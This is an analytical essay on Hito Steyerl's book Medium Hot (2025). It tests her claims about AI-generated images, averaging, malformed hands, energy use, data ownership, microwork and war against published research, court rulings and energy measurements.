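# Hito Steyerl's Medium Hot (2025): AI images, energy, ownership and war

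## What is Medium Hot, and how does it build on "Mean Images"?

Hito Steyerl is a German artist, filmmaker and essayist who works in Berlin. She gained international attention with *November* (2004), a film about a friend who died in the Kurdish conflict and the pictures of that friend that kept circulating afterwards. ArtReview's *Hito Steyerl* (2014) describes how her other films and her essays also explore what happens to an image as people copy it, edit it and pass it on.

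*Medium Hot: Images in the Age of Heat*, which Verso published in May 2025, collects Hito Steyerl's essays on AI and images. They cover image-making experiments from 2017 to 2024, according to ArtReview's *Hito Steyerl's 'Medium Hot'*. Steyerl expected the essays to date quickly and writes that they may become "time capsules for future historians", a line that Harrison (2025) quotes with some impatience in *Another Bullshit Night in Slop City*.

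Smith-Laing (2025), in *Can art survive the AI juggernaut?*, takes the title as a nod to the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. In 1964 McLuhan sorted media into "hot" ones, such as film and radio, which leave the audience little to do, and "cool" ones, such as television, the telephone and the cartoon, which need more participation. ArtReview adds a second source, Haskell Wexler's *Medium Cool* (1969), a film about a television cameraman so hardened to violence that his first instinct is to record it. Steyerl also means heat literally. It refers to a warming climate and to wars, and it is one of the thermodynamic terms she uses to describe how AI makes pictures.

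*Medium Hot* (Steyerl, 2025) has an introduction and eleven chapters. The first, "'The Hardest Part'", is about statistical image-making and war economies. "Burnt-Out Images" (chapter 2) describes image generation in terms of heat and disorder, and the title essay (chapter 3) applies those terms to political economy. "Knuckleporn or Phocomelia" (chapter 4) is about the deformed bodies in AI pictures. Chapter 5 is "Mean Images", a 2023 essay from *New Left Review* that Harrison calls the backbone of the collection. Chapter 6, "The Digital Rift: From Poor Images to Power Images", connects "Mean Images" to a much older essay by Steyerl and to electricity. Chapter 8 is about why AI developers bother with art, and chapter 10 is about human extinction. The last chapter is a choose-your-own-adventure game about the art world that credits the language model GPT-3 as co-author.

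### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of Steyerl's terms are based on how a diffusion model works. This is an image generator trained to remove random noise step by step until a picture matching a text prompt appears. *Derivate. Zum Reproduktionsbegriff synthetisch generierter Bilder* (Hunger, 2025) describes the procedure for Stable Diffusion, the generator Steyerl used.

Stable Diffusion was trained on captioned pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs that software gathered from the web. About 2.3 billion of the captions are in English. Harrison reports that more than 155 million pictures came from Pinterest and 140 million from the shopping platform Shopify, and sees the bias of capital in this, though the two together supplied only about 5 percent of the collection. A separate model called CLIP links words to pictures. It turns each caption and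 each image into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that matching captions and pictures lie close together.

Next comes the noise. A program takes a training picture and adds random noise in small steps until nothing else remains. In symbols, the noisy picture at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the original picture, ε is the random noise, and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the steps go on. The program added the noise itself, so it knows the right answer to the question it then puts to a neural network: given this noisy picture, the step number and the caption, what was ε? Training adjusts the network to make the squared error of its guesses as small as possible over the whole collection.

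To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise and the program removes some of it, guided by the vector of the prompt. Hunger says this takes about 15 to 20 steps. He prints such a series of images, with the title of Caspar David Friedrich's painting *Wanderer above the Sea of Fog* as the prompt. The image changes a great deal in the first steps and only gradually from the seventh on. The program can't compute the last image directly and has to go through the earlier ones. Different starting noise produces a different picture.

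Steyerl describes this in terms of physics. In her account, a clear picture is "cool" and diffusion heats it into disorder. Kirkus Reviews quotes the book as saying that "image generation proceeds by reversing this process of entropy".

### The portrait

The central example in "Mean Images" is Steyerl's own face. According to Barth's *Residual Images* (2025), Steyerl used Have I Been Trained?, a search tool by Mathew Dryhurst and Holly Herndon, in spring 2023 and found pictures of her artworks and of herself in LAION-5B. She then asked Stable Diffusion for an "Image of Hito Steyerl". Harrison describes the resulting face as gaunt and creased, with a texture closer to silicone than to flesh. Barth sees deep furrows under dramatic lighting and untidy hair, and finds it hard to describe the picture without the vocabulary of caricature.

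Steyerl calls the result a mean image, punning on "mean" as the statistical average and as shabby and unkind. Barth also hears the means to an end. Cox (2024), in *Photography at a Standstill*, quotes Steyerl's phrase for the labour and machinery behind such pictures, "the means of mean production".

The portrait is a poor likeness, but Steyerl treats it as a document of "how society, through a filter of average internet garbage, sees me" rather than as a botched photograph. A generated picture lacks the trace that a photograph carries of whatever stood in front of the camera, and in her account it refers to probability instead. She then turns to the history of statistics, which developed alongside eugenics, and to facial recognition. A system that shows what is likely also marks people who deviate from it, and Cox quotes her term for this, "stochastic discrimination".

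Barth objects to the first step, arguing that image generators are built to produce generic images, so a bad likeness of one named person is unsurprising. The meanness may lie less in the picture than in the expectation that a picture of somebody should resemble them, which Barth traces to photography. She attributes the unpleasantness of the output to how the industry heaps images together and treats them as refuse, rather than to a direct transfer from the training pictures, and proposes the name "residual images" instead.

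Barth's objection has merit. A simpler objection is that the portrait is a single sample. Different starting noise would have produced a different face, perhaps a kinder one, so one picture can't show what the model produces on average. Finding out how the model typically depicts Steyerl would take a few hundred portraits of her, and a few hundred of other people her age for comparison. The portrait works very well as an illustration, but it is weak evidence for a claim about society.

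### From poor images to power images

The mean image develops from an earlier concept, the poor image. Steyerl (2009), in *In Defense of the Poor Image*, used the term for low-resolution, much-copied pictures that circulate online, such as pirated films, thumbnails and phone videos smuggled out of museums. She defended them, with reservations. Commercial cinema had pushed experimental film out of sight, and bad copies made it available again; she counted at least twenty torrents of Chris Marker's film essays. The same networks also carried hate speech, spam and pornography, and they drew users into unpaid work. But a poor image had an original somewhere, and its damage was evidence that people had cared enough to convert, subtitle and upload it again.

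"Mean Images" (2023) adds a statistical kind of poverty to the one described in "In Defense of the Poor Image" (2009), where images lose quality as users copy and share them. A mean image has no single original and hasn't been degraded by users, and it can be perfectly sharp. It is poor in the sense that it shows what is likely.

The book's other terms describe the same AI pictures from different angles. "Burnt-out image" names the product of diffusion, seen as a thermal process. Steyerl extends the term to workers in digital industries, who, in a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, "take on the role of noise particles", scattered and easy to exploit. "Derivative image" draws on finance. A financial derivative takes its value from an underlying asset, and Steyerl's derivative image similarly depends on pictures taken from other people, or in her words on "large-scale data theft". The idea was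 already in "Mean Images", where she spoke of "subprime visibility", a picture with a bad credit rating. Cox notes that she borrowed it from the theorist Jonathan Beller. Hunger has since built an account of AI pictures on the comparison with finance. ArtReview fairly calls the set of terms bloated and overlapping, since "burnt-out" and "derivative" could replace each other in many sentences without much loss.

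"Power image" is Steyerl's term for images that depend on concentrated electricity, computing and political or corporate power. Wessel (2023), in *Poor Power Images in the Work of Hito Steyerl*, finds the idea in a 2018 lecture with the artist Trevor Paglen, which contains the formula "electricity is money is image". In a 2022 interview, Steyerl said that poor images no longer existed in their old form and that power images had replaced them. She was therefore using the idea of the power image before that of the mean image, and chapter 6 of *Medium Hot* joins the two.

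An argument about stagnation links *Medium Hot* to "Mean Images". Steyerl (2025), in *Medios calientes*, the Spanish edition, starts from critics who think that culture has stopped moving. One of them, the brand strategist Alex Murrell, collected examples from hundreds of websites to show that cars, cities, products and even people now look much the same in digital marketing. Another writer, Tim O'Neill, then remade many of Murrell's product photographs with the image generator Midjourney and got strikingly similar results. Steyerl's new claim is that keeping culture this static takes a great deal of energy, because software has to break down and recombine all that data. She coins a word for the resources behind a picture (*imergía* in the Spanish), modelled on "emergy", the term that the researchers Barath Raghavan and Justin Ma used in 2011 for the energy that goes into building the internet's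 hardware. Images require this energy, she writes, whatever they depict, even if it is nothing intelligible.

Steyerl's question about a picture changes from what it looks like to what making it consumes. In 2009 she ranked images by resolution. By 2025, 4K is the industrial standard and resolution is less useful to her, so she asks who hoards the data and who supplies the electricity. She illustrates the change with the story of a filmmaker she met in Sarajevo, who lost his negatives when an armed gang robbed his home during the siege of the 1990s. The thieves wanted the silver in the negatives, about 141 grams for two hours of black-and-white 35 mm, and had no interest in the film itself. She suggests that companies collecting images as training data care about as little what the pictures show.

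Steyerl ended her 2009 essay by saying that the poor image was about "its own real conditions of existence", so she was already looking behind the screen then, and her newer work is not a clean break. She has since added energy to the analysis, though she introduces *imergía* as a bridge between metaphor and matter and gives it no unit. Wessel, writing before the book appeared, doubts that a new kind of image has succeeded the poor image. The expensive new pictures are often blurred and full of glitches, they rest on badly paid work, and Steyerl's own large video installations consume a lot of electricity. Wessel prefers the term "poor power images", which seems a better description of flawed pictures generated in a data centre, such as a hand with six fingers.

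### Do image generators produce averages?

Steyerl calls AI pictures "averaged versions of mass online booty", as quoted by Barth, and "a rendition of correlated averages", as quoted by Cox. Both phrases are wrong if taken literally, because a diffusion model draws a sample from the range of pictures that its training has made likely. If half the cats in the training data are black and half are white, the pixel average is a grey smear, but the model produces a black cat about half the time and a white one the other half. Cox notes that critics often compare AI pictures with the composites of the Victorian statistician Francis Galton, who did make real averages by exposing several portraits on one plate.

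"Correlated averages" is still a decent description of the network's predictions at each step, though a poor one of the finished picture. A network that minimises squared error predicts the mean of all the pictures that could lie under the noise. At the first step, those include nearly everything the prompt allows, so using that prediction as the final image would produce a blur. Working in small steps avoids this because each step narrows the possibilities for the next.

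It is still true that the samples cluster around what is common, and this weaker claim is probably the one that matters to Steyerl. Even a perfectly faithful model would seldom show a rare thing unprompted, and in practice the clustering is often worse. *POET* (2025), a paper on a tool for more varied image generation, starts from this problem. Someone who types one prompt into Stable Diffusion, DALL-E or Flux and asks for several pictures will often get pictures that are too much alike. The tool looks for the features that ten such pictures share in order to vary them.

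In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (2025), Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau connected a version of Stable Diffusion, which generates images, to LLaVA, which describes them. Stable Diffusion made a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it, and the description became the next prompt, for 100 rounds with no human involved. The researchers chose 100 starting prompts to be as different from one another as possible and ran each at seven settings of LLaVA's randomness, for a total of 700 runs. One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents for a fragile peace deal, drifted to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and ended in a luxurious red room. The other runs also drifted to generic scenes, which the researchers call "visual elevator music". When they grouped the 700 final descriptions, 12 clusters fitted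 best, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night.

The experiment supports Steyerl's thesis up to a point. The clustering method will divide any collection into groups, so the 12 groups are a convenient summary, not a count of everything the models can draw. A bigger difficulty for a thesis about images is that the rate of drift depended more on the model describing the pictures than on the one generating them. Hintze and colleagues repeated the experiment with four image generators and four describers, running each pairing 40 times. The choice of describer accounted for 13.6 percent of the variation in how far the content moved from one step to the next, while the choice of image generator accounted for 0.2 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. The generators may still contribute to the drift, since the four closely resemble one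 another and may all move the content in the same direction. But part of the blandness comes from turning pictures into words and back. Hintze and colleagues compare their loops with old experiments in which people reproduced a story or drawing from memory, one after another, and the content shifted towards what they already expected.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports loops that settle even faster, some of them starting from photographs of faces. From the second round on, each image's similarity to the previous one was generally above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. This measures whether a loop settles, but not whether different loops settle on similar images, which was the surprising part of the earlier result.

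Both experiments used loops, whereas most people who make a picture stop after one or two. Loops are more relevant to Steyerl's forecast, reported by ArtReview, that slop will eventually overrun the generators as their own output returns to them as training data. *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) tests a version of this by repeatedly retraining models on synthetic material. The diffusion models lost variety, and their colours grew more saturated from the first generation. Models that write captions did not lose variety in the same way, and the paper describes ways to slow the decline. The danger is therefore real for image generators trained on their own output, but collapse is not inevitable in machine learning.

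None of this isolates AI as the cause of a bland visual culture. Steyerl concedes that marketing pictures had already come to look alike before AI image generators arrived. O'Neill's Midjourney copies don't settle the question either, since Midjourney may make pictures blander than the ones it learned from, or it may have learned from pictures that were already bland.

### Hands

Steyerl calls the bodies that Stable Diffusion 3 produced "knuckleporn". Smith-Laing describes them as smoothed, misshapen, truncated and elongated. The chapter's title pairs the word with phocomelia, a condition in which hands or feet grow close to the trunk. ArtReview reports that Steyerl compares such figures with medieval art and reads the mistakes as "a reflection of the social constellations" in the data.

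Research from 2026 suggests that AI image generators still have trouble with hands, though many people expected the problem to disappear. *Hands Are Hard*, an instructional art object about AI's "bad hands", warned that the systems would eventually draw them properly, and that anyone who relied on hands to spot a fake would then need another method. *ArtifactLens* (2026) compares five collections of labelled AI images, and in every one the most frequent defect label concerns hands, with shares from 23.7 to 63 percent. These shares describe the labels in test collections, not how often a given generator spoils a hand. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), which gathers 475 images with visible faults, also finds them most often in hands and limbs. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) still instructs an automatic checker to look for six or more fingers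 on one hand, missing fingers and fused fingers. *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (August 2026), a study in which people marked the defects they saw, concluded that complex people and hands remain a significant challenge for the best models.

So Steyerl's example has lasted, but her explanation of it is more doubtful. *ArtifactLens* offers a simpler one, that hands are small and full of intricate detail. The example also fits poorly with the theory in "Mean Images" that AI pictures show only what is likely. Nearly every hand in the training data has five fingers, and so does the average hand. When a model draws a sixth finger, it has produced something unlikely and failed to reproduce the norm, which the theory cannot explain.

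## Does making images with AI heat the planet, as the book argues?

Steyerl argues in chapter 6 that making images with AI heats the planet. The journal *Nueva Sociedad* printed part of the chapter as an essay. *Las imágenes en la era del calor* (Steyerl, 2025) begins with the quantity of pictures online. In 2023 people uploaded 500 minutes of video to YouTube every second, 30,000 times as much as one person could watch in that time. Steyerl adds that three centuries of uploads would take as long to watch as *Homo sapiens* has existed, though at that rate ten years of uploads would be enough.

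Steyerl argues that such a large mass of data has inertia and favours new pictures that recombine old ones which were popular and upset nobody. *Visual slop*, Short's review in the *Morning Star*, quotes her English wording: digital cultures "converge towards this mean, orbiting around median styles". Producing such similar images takes a great deal of energy, much of it from fossil fuel, and Steyerl sees American fracked gas being offered as if there were no alternative. She also quotes a 2024 Bloomberg report that planned data centres in Saudi Arabia, Ireland and Malaysia would need more electricity at full capacity than the available renewables can supply.

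Burning the fuel warms the climate, which affects harvests, water supplies, epidemics, migration and conflict. In a line that ArtReview quotes, Steyerl concludes that data-based cultures may be stagnant, but they "heat atmospheres, move people, and burn through resources".

### Measuring the resources behind an image

*Imergía*, Steyerl's measure of those resources, is broader than Raghavan and Ma's "emergy" because it covers everything that goes into making and distributing an image, as well as the image's interactions with other systems. She told Afonso Dias Ramos of the magazine *Electra* that the new question is "how much power is the image backed by?" Her answer includes the energy used to render, store and retrieve a picture, and whatever makes it more visible than other pictures.

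Nobody could put a number on all of that. The physical part is easier, and although Steyerl gives no formula, one might look like this:

energy per image = E_run + (E_train + E_build) / N

E_run is the electricity for generating, storing and sending one picture. E_train is the energy for training the model, E_build is the energy for building the hardware, and N is the number of pictures that share those two amounts. Making more pictures therefore lowers the energy per picture but raises the total.

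In *The Hidden Cost of an Image*, Bertazzini, Albisani and colleagues (2025) measured the generating part of E_run for 17 image generators that anyone can download. In a preliminary test, they requested images of 100 different subjects, ten times each, and found that the subject made no significant difference to the energy used. This supports Steyerl's remark that images require energy whatever they depict, but it weakens her link between energy and sameness. If a strange picture takes as much energy as a bland one, blandness doesn't add to the energy use. She can still object that the industry uses a lot of energy to produce a dull culture.

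### The digital metabolic rift

Steyerl takes her account of waste from Karl Marx. Before industrial agriculture, human excrement fertilised the fields that grew people's food. Marx called this circulation a social metabolism. Long transport routes and industrial farming broke it, and the waste piled up in the cities, where it caused epidemics and pollution. In a 1999 article, the sociologist John Bellamy Foster used Marx's idea of a "metabolic rift" to describe how capitalism estranges people from the natural conditions of their existence.

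Steyerl admits that data isn't a natural condition of anyone's existence, so she draws on the Marxist economist Alfred Sohn-Rethel, who argued that exchange creates an artificial "second nature". People make data, platforms separate them from it, and companies treat it as a free natural resource. In Steyerl's digital metabolic rift, this data piles up as waste instead of returning to use. The hoarded waste "toxifies physical but also intellectual and political climates", in a phrase Harrison quotes.

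She extends the comparison to the remedy. Nineteenth-century cities needed huge public sanitation works to clean up their water, and private companies that profited from bad water management obstructed the works. Some sold water but refused to drain the sewage. Steyerl would like similar public works for information technology, but she thinks a war economy centred on AI is more likely.

The analogy works well for ownership and public health, but less well for the metabolism itself. A harvest removes nutrients from the soil, but when a company copies a photograph, the photographer still has it, though perhaps gets fewer commissions. Marx was also concerned that waste did not return to the soil. AI pictures create nearly the opposite problem, because they return to the generators as training data.

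### Energy per request, picture and video

For text, Steyerl relies on a 2024 report in the *New Yorker* that ChatGPT answered about 200 million requests a day and used more than half a million kilowatt-hours to do it. That comes to about 2.5 watt-hours (Wh) per request.

Newer figures are about a tenth of this. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, monitored Google's own machines and found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh. That figure includes energy for cooling and for the idle machines Google keeps ready for busy periods. A narrower method, like those common in earlier studies, would have given 0.10 Wh. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar figure for ChatGPT, 0.34 Wh, but didn't explain how the company calculated it.

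Google's figure excludes training, and as a median it gives little indication of how much energy the most demanding requests use. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the average answer took 0.05 Wh in ordinary conversation and 1.3 Wh for graduate-level science questions that a model reasons through at length, counting only the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. Steyerl's number may also have been reasonable when she chose it. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy for a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies that it had been nearly 8 Wh the year before.

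Bertazzini and colleagues ran more than 9,000 image-generation tests on a single workstation. The median energy per image ranged from 0.086 Wh for the most efficient model to 4.08 Wh for the least efficient. Resolution may no longer indicate an image's status, as Steyerl says, but doubling it still multiplied the energy by between 1.3 and 4.7, depending on the model.

Video is far more expensive, for a reason that Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, worked out for a model called WAN2.1. The model divides a clip into small blocks of space and time. Their number is

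ℓ = (1 + T/4) · (H/16) · (W/16)

where T is the number of frames and H and W are the height and width in pixels. A clip of 81 frames at 720 × 1280 has about 76,500 blocks. At every denoising step the model compares each block with every other, so the work grows roughly with ℓ², and a clip twice as long takes nearly four times the energy. Twice as many denoising steps only double it. The measurements followed these predictions closely.

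The larger version of WAN2.1 took more than half an hour on one GPU to make such a clip, about five seconds long, and the whole machine used 415 Wh. Chung and colleagues' results imply that the same model uses only about 80 Wh at 480 × 832, counting the GPUs alone. Most of the difference is due to the lower resolution.

| Output | Energy | What the measurement covers | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
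| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | Computers, idle machines and cooling | Elsworth and colleagues |
| Picture, most economical of 17 models | 0.086 Wh | One workstation | Bertazzini and colleagues |
| Picture, most expensive of 17 models | 4.08 Wh | One workstation | Bertazzini and colleagues |
| Five-second clip, LTX-Video, 512 × 704 | 3.7 Wh | GPU, main processor and memory | Delavande and colleagues |
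| Five-second clip, larger WAN2.1, 720 × 1280 | 415 Wh | GPU, main processor and memory | Delavande and colleagues |
| Clip of 129 frames, HunyuanVideo, 720p | 322 Wh | GPUs only | Chung and colleagues |

Anyone can download all the picture and video models tested here. Companies such as Midjourney keep theirs closed, so outsiders can't run the same tests on them.

Someone who makes 100 pictures a day with the most energy-intensive picture model uses 408 Wh a day, or about 149 kWh a year. Elsworth and colleagues equate 0.24 Wh with just under nine seconds of television, which implies a set of about 100 watts, so the daily pictures use as much electricity as about four hours of television. With the least energy-intensive model, the same number of pictures uses 3 kWh a year, equivalent to some 31 hours of television. But making a single 415 Wh clip a day uses about as much electricity over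 the year as making 100 pictures a day with the most energy-intensive model.

### Total demand

Steyerl's argument is about total energy use, so the small amount of energy used per picture doesn't refute it. The 2018 lecture she gave with Paglen, which Wessel quotes, included the prediction that "image production will also account for a great deal of global power consumption".

In *Medium Hot*, Steyerl cites the journalist Brian Calvert, who wrote in 2024 that by 2028 AI might use more energy than Iceland did in 2021. Iceland used roughly 19 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity that year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Running at full load all year, that equipment would use 8.3 TWh, not counting cooling. Three such sites would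 use more than Iceland did, so Calvert's forecast now looks cautious. Short, reviewing the book, says a very large data centre needs 100 megawatts, and Colossus 2 already has more than nine times that.

The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (April 2025) that the world's data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, and expected them to use about 945 TWh in 2030. Steyerl's other comparison, that data centres will use as much energy as India by 2034, is much bolder. It can only be about electricity, a minor part of India's energy use.

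Two more of the figures Steyerl takes from Calvert are hard to reconcile. According to the first, the computing power behind AI doubles every 100 days, or grows about twelvefold a year. According to the second, AI's energy use grows by 26 to 36 percent a year. Both could be true of the same systems only if the energy needed for a given amount of computing fell about ninefold every year. The first figure probably describes the largest new models and the second the industry as a whole. Steyerl warns that all these figures will change within months.

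None of this gives the share of electricity that goes to making images. The studies of single pictures and clips measure the energy each one takes, but don't count how many people make. If images ever account for a great deal of the world's electricity, it will be because of video. A billion pictures a day from the most energy-intensive model would take about 1.5 TWh a year, less than a fifth of what Colossus 2 would use at full load. A billion of the 415 Wh clips a day would take about 150 TWh a year, more than a third of what all data centres used in 2024.

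Coal and gas generate somewhat more than half of the electricity that data centres use, according to the International Energy Agency's report, so Steyerl is right about the fuel on average. Individual sites differ, and she mentions Microsoft's plan for a nuclear plant to supply one of its AI centres. The comparison with Iceland doesn't help here, because Iceland gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower and geothermal heat.

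A gas-fired power station emits roughly 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, generating the heavy user's 149 kWh emits about 60 kg a year. If gas had powered every data centre in 2024, generating their electricity would have emitted about 170 million tonnes, less than half a percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from energy. AI pictures would account for only part of that.

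AI images do heat the planet, as does anything that runs on electricity from fossil fuels, but so far only slightly. The last step of the book's argument, from images to displaced people, is also true only to a slight degree, because climate change does drive people from their homes but no one could trace a particular displacement to image generators. The more immediate danger, described in the Bloomberg report, is that new data centres could need more electricity than a country's renewables can supply and disrupt its plans to give up fossil fuels.

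### Would efficiency solve the problem?

An engineer might reply that the problem is shrinking by itself. Google's 33-fold energy saving in one year is about as large as the thirty- to fortyfold increase that Steyerl attributes to putting machine learning into search. Elsworth and colleagues also report that carbon emissions per prompt fell 44-fold. Most of this reduction came from using less electricity, since emissions per unit of electricity fell by only about a quarter.

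Studies of making pictures and video with AI haven't found savings on that scale. Chung and colleagues compared two generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips at equal speed limits, and the newer one typically used 15 percent less energy for pictures and 4 percent less for video. Bertazzini and colleagues stored the models' numbers at lower precision, a common way to save memory, and most of the models then used more energy.

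Steyerl anticipates the objection. Better procedures may eventually reduce consumption, she writes, but they may also enlarge the market. Economists call this a rebound effect, and it isn't inevitable: after a 33-fold saving, use has to grow more than 33-fold before the total rises. Still, the way data centres operate gives her reply some force. Many of them have a fixed supply of power, because new supply takes years to build, and Chung and colleagues show what efficiency means for such a site:

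throughput / power = (work / time) / (energy / time) = work / energy

If the energy per picture halves, the site can make twice as many pictures with the same electricity. An operator with customers waiting has good reason to do that and little reason to switch machines off. Users can also switch from pictures to video. Replacing a 4 Wh picture with a 415 Wh clip uses about 100 times as much energy, which cancels many improvements in the model's efficiency.

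Short reports that in the book Steyerl places some hope in small technology firms that would run "minimum viable configurations" on renewable power. Bertazzini and colleagues' results are encouraging for that idea. In their test, the model that used the most energy used about 46 times as much as the one that used the least, and some of the models that made the best pictures were also among the most efficient.

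## Who controls AI image-making, and how does the book connect it to war?

In 2009 Steyerl was interested in who could get a picture into circulation. In chapter 6 of *Medium Hot*, she argues that hoarding pictures now matters more, because AI companies need enormous quantities of training data. They divert pictures from the web, reduce them to features in a vector space and recombine them into something bland. She adds that moving data freely between platforms counts as a crime unless the platforms do the looting themselves. In her account, near-monopolies that keep data in company silos are replacing an exchange of images that was at least partly open.

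This fits Midjourney and OpenAI, which don't publish the pictures their image generators were trained on, but not LAION-5B, which a non-profit organisation published as a free list of links and captions. Steyerl found her own face there only because the list was open. Her complaint in that case is about consent and payment. In "Mean Images", she writes that property rights in digital capitalism protect rich owners, while anyone else "can be routinely stolen from".

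According to ArtReview, Steyerl also warns that creative workers may become dependent on "proprietary pipelines", which tie their work and files to companies such as Adobe and Google. In "Mean Images" she expected AI to replace relatively few designers, programmers and bookkeepers outright, while more of them would have to rent services built on their own labour.

ArtReview's example is Adobe's terms of service. Adobe changed them in February 2024 and that June used a pop-up to ask customers to accept wording about automated access to their content. Many thought this allowed Adobe to train AI on their work. Adobe replied that it had never trained its image generator, Firefly, on customers' files, apart from pictures that people submit to its stock library, and it soon wrote this into the terms. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of data theft but better evidence of dependence, because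 customers had to accept the terms to keep using programs that many of them couldn't work without.

### Microworkers and the Janus problem

Microworkers are paid small sums to label, filter or correct data for AI systems. "Mean Images" quotes one in a large German city who filtered sexual content and pictures of self-harm. Everyone on the worker's floor was foreign and had at least a master's degree. The company had tried replacing them with software, but it was too inaccurate. Other microworkers were Syrian refugees who had to review images of earthquake damage in their own home towns, sometimes of their own ruined houses. War had driven them to Germany, and Steyerl argues that it supplied the industry with cheap labour.

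These refugees, however, were cleaning up social media, not preparing pictures for an image generator. As Steyerl also says, most of the labour behind Stable Diffusion was done without pay by the people who took, uploaded and described the pictures in LAION-5B. Paid data work can go well beyond labelling. The Social Science Research Council describes tasks in which workers upload selfies, pictures of friends and family, or photographs of rooms in their homes.

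Steyerl connects the hidden workers to a glitch in DreamFusion, a 2022 program that turns a text prompt into a 3D model. Its models often had several faces pointing in different directions, which users called the Janus problem after the two-faced Roman god. She suggests that the training data contained too many faces, and compares the program to a coin with heads on both sides. She adds that the ghostly faces in AI pictures may be "portraits of the hidden microlabourers".

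Steyerl's suspicion about the cause is partly right. DreamFusion has no 3D objects to learn from. It renders its unfinished model from a random angle, uses an ordinary image generator to work out how that view could look more like the prompt, adjusts the model, and repeats from another angle. The generator handles each view separately, and most photographs of a squirrel show its face, so every side of the squirrel tends to get a face. The process doesn't involve microworkers' faces, and Steyerl's reading is a metaphor, as her "perhaps" suggests.

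### Would more diverse data help?

Steyerl rejects the usual remedy for a biased model, which is to train it on more varied data. She begins with MS-Celeb-1M, a 2016 Microsoft collection of 10 million pictures of 100,000 people, including her. The artists Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace drew attention to it. Researchers who wanted face recognition to work better on people who weren't white used the collection to build another dataset, Racial Faces in the Wild. They ran the pictures through a commercial program, Face++, and used its racial scores to sort people as Caucasian, Asian, Indian or African.

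Steyerl objects that a fairer face recogniser is also a better tool for policing minorities. SenseTime, a Chinese company whose surveillance software the authorities used to track Uighurs until April 2019, took an interest in this research too. She writes that it "seems" the improvement was soon put into practice there. Only part of this account is well supported. The paper introducing Racial Faces in the Wild appeared in December 2018, about four months before SenseTime's involvement ended, so that dataset could have contributed little, but MS-Celeb-1M had been available for much longer.

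ArtReview reports that Steyerl also objects to diverse data because it would mean more work for microworkers and more data theft. Both reasons leave out the people a bad system harms. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 after face recognition wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Even if one opposes police face recognition altogether, as Steyerl in effect does, its errors harm people where the police already use it. Her argument is also much weaker for image generators, since one that draws women when asked for a picture of a surgeon doesn't help anyone track women.

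### Do open models disperse control?

Stable Diffusion, the model at the centre of "Mean Images", does not fit easily with the idea of proprietary pipelines. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Its early versions work on a good home computer, so an artist can use them without a subscription, such as Adobe's, or a connection to a company's servers. The licence for version 3.5 is free for individuals and for businesses with revenue below $1 million a year.

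Chinese companies have also released many such models. Two of the video generators in the energy tests are Chinese: WAN2.1, from Alibaba, and HunyuanVideo, from Tencent. American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb, for example, runs part of its customer service on Qwen, a language model from Alibaba.

Open weights let people use a finished model but don't give them the means to train the next one. Training the first Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 processor-hours on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. A developer can also stop releasing its best models. Black Forest Labs, founded by former Stability AI researchers, released smaller versions of its generator Flux in 2024 but kept the best one behind a paid service. Steyerl raised a similar point with Bauman (2025) in *Hito Steyerl on How It Uses Us*, asking whether opponents of autocracy control any data centres, supply chains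 or energy. She saw no chance of that in the short term.

Control over AI image-making is more dispersed than Steyerl's account suggests, at least for anyone willing to use something other than the best model. Researchers, some of them at Huawei, trained a competitive image generator, PixArt-alpha, in about a tenth of Stable Diffusion's processor time, for about $26,000. Steyerl told Somaini (2026), in *3 Questions for Hito Steyerl*, that she is now building her own generator, Lossy, on that design. PixArt-alpha was cheap partly because it reused components that richer organisations had already trained, including a text model from Google. Still, a university or an arts organisation could afford to train an image generator of this kind, though a leading language model is far beyond its means.

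### Copyright

Courts have given mixed support to her charge of theft. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued the organisation behind LAION-5B for copying one of his pictures. He lost in Hamburg in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion isn't an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model doesn't store them. Getty had already dropped its claim about training, for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. A week after the London ruling, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

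Getty mostly lost despite being a large company, so copyright doesn't reliably protect rich owners either. Some individuals have done better. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a suit over pirated copies it had downloaded. The judge had found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. But the settlement covered only works registered with the US Copyright Office, and few people register the photographs they post online. The people whose pictures fill LAION-5B are still unpaid, much as Steyerl says.

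### From face recognition to targeting

Smith-Laing quotes Steyerl's view that image generation makes warfare, marketing and surveillance "variations on the same spectrum". The technologies do overlap. CLIP, which links words to pictures in Stable Diffusion, can also sort photographs into categories, as a surveillance system must. The histories overlap too. Harvey notes in *Origins and Endpoints* that much of the academic work on face recognition in the United States was funded in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. But people who generate images aren't contributing to warfare or surveillance just because the systems share a technique.

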